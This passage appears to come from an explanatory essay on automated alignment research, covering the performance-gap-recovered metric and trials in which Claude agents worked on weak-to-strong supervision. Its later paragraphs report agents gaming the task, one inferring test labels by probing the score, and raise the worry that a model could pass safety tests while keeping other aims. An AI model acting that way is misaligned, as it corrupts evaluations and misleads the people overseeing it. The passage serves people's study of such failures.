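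```
PGR  =  (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)
```

If the teacher scored 60% and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on data the agents hadn't used, with a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

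One method that scored 0.93 resembles an attempt to elicit latent knowledge. It searched the student's internal activity for a signal that behaved like a judgment of which answer was better. It then used the student's knowledge to help correct the teacher's labels, by giving more weight to those that agreed with the signal.

The success didn't carry over to a production model. When the researchers adapted one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and combines the label with how strongly the strong model favors each answer. Sonnet 4's base model only slightly favored one answer over another when it had to respond with a single letter, and the researchers suspect that a better way of asking would have helped. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective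 method, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial didn't test the best one. The result is weak evidence against the overall approach, but it shows that a high score on small models can depend on peculiarities of the models and data.

The agents also provided examples of X without "only X". On the mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. On the coding task, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a third that worked out the test labels by varying its answers and watching the score. Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify these entries because people could still understand the agents' methods.

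A later trial on a large model went better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to correct alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. A weaker model can therefore find training that improves a stronger one's test results. But those results cover only failures that the tests can detect, and a model could score highly by behaving well during tests while keeping its other aims.
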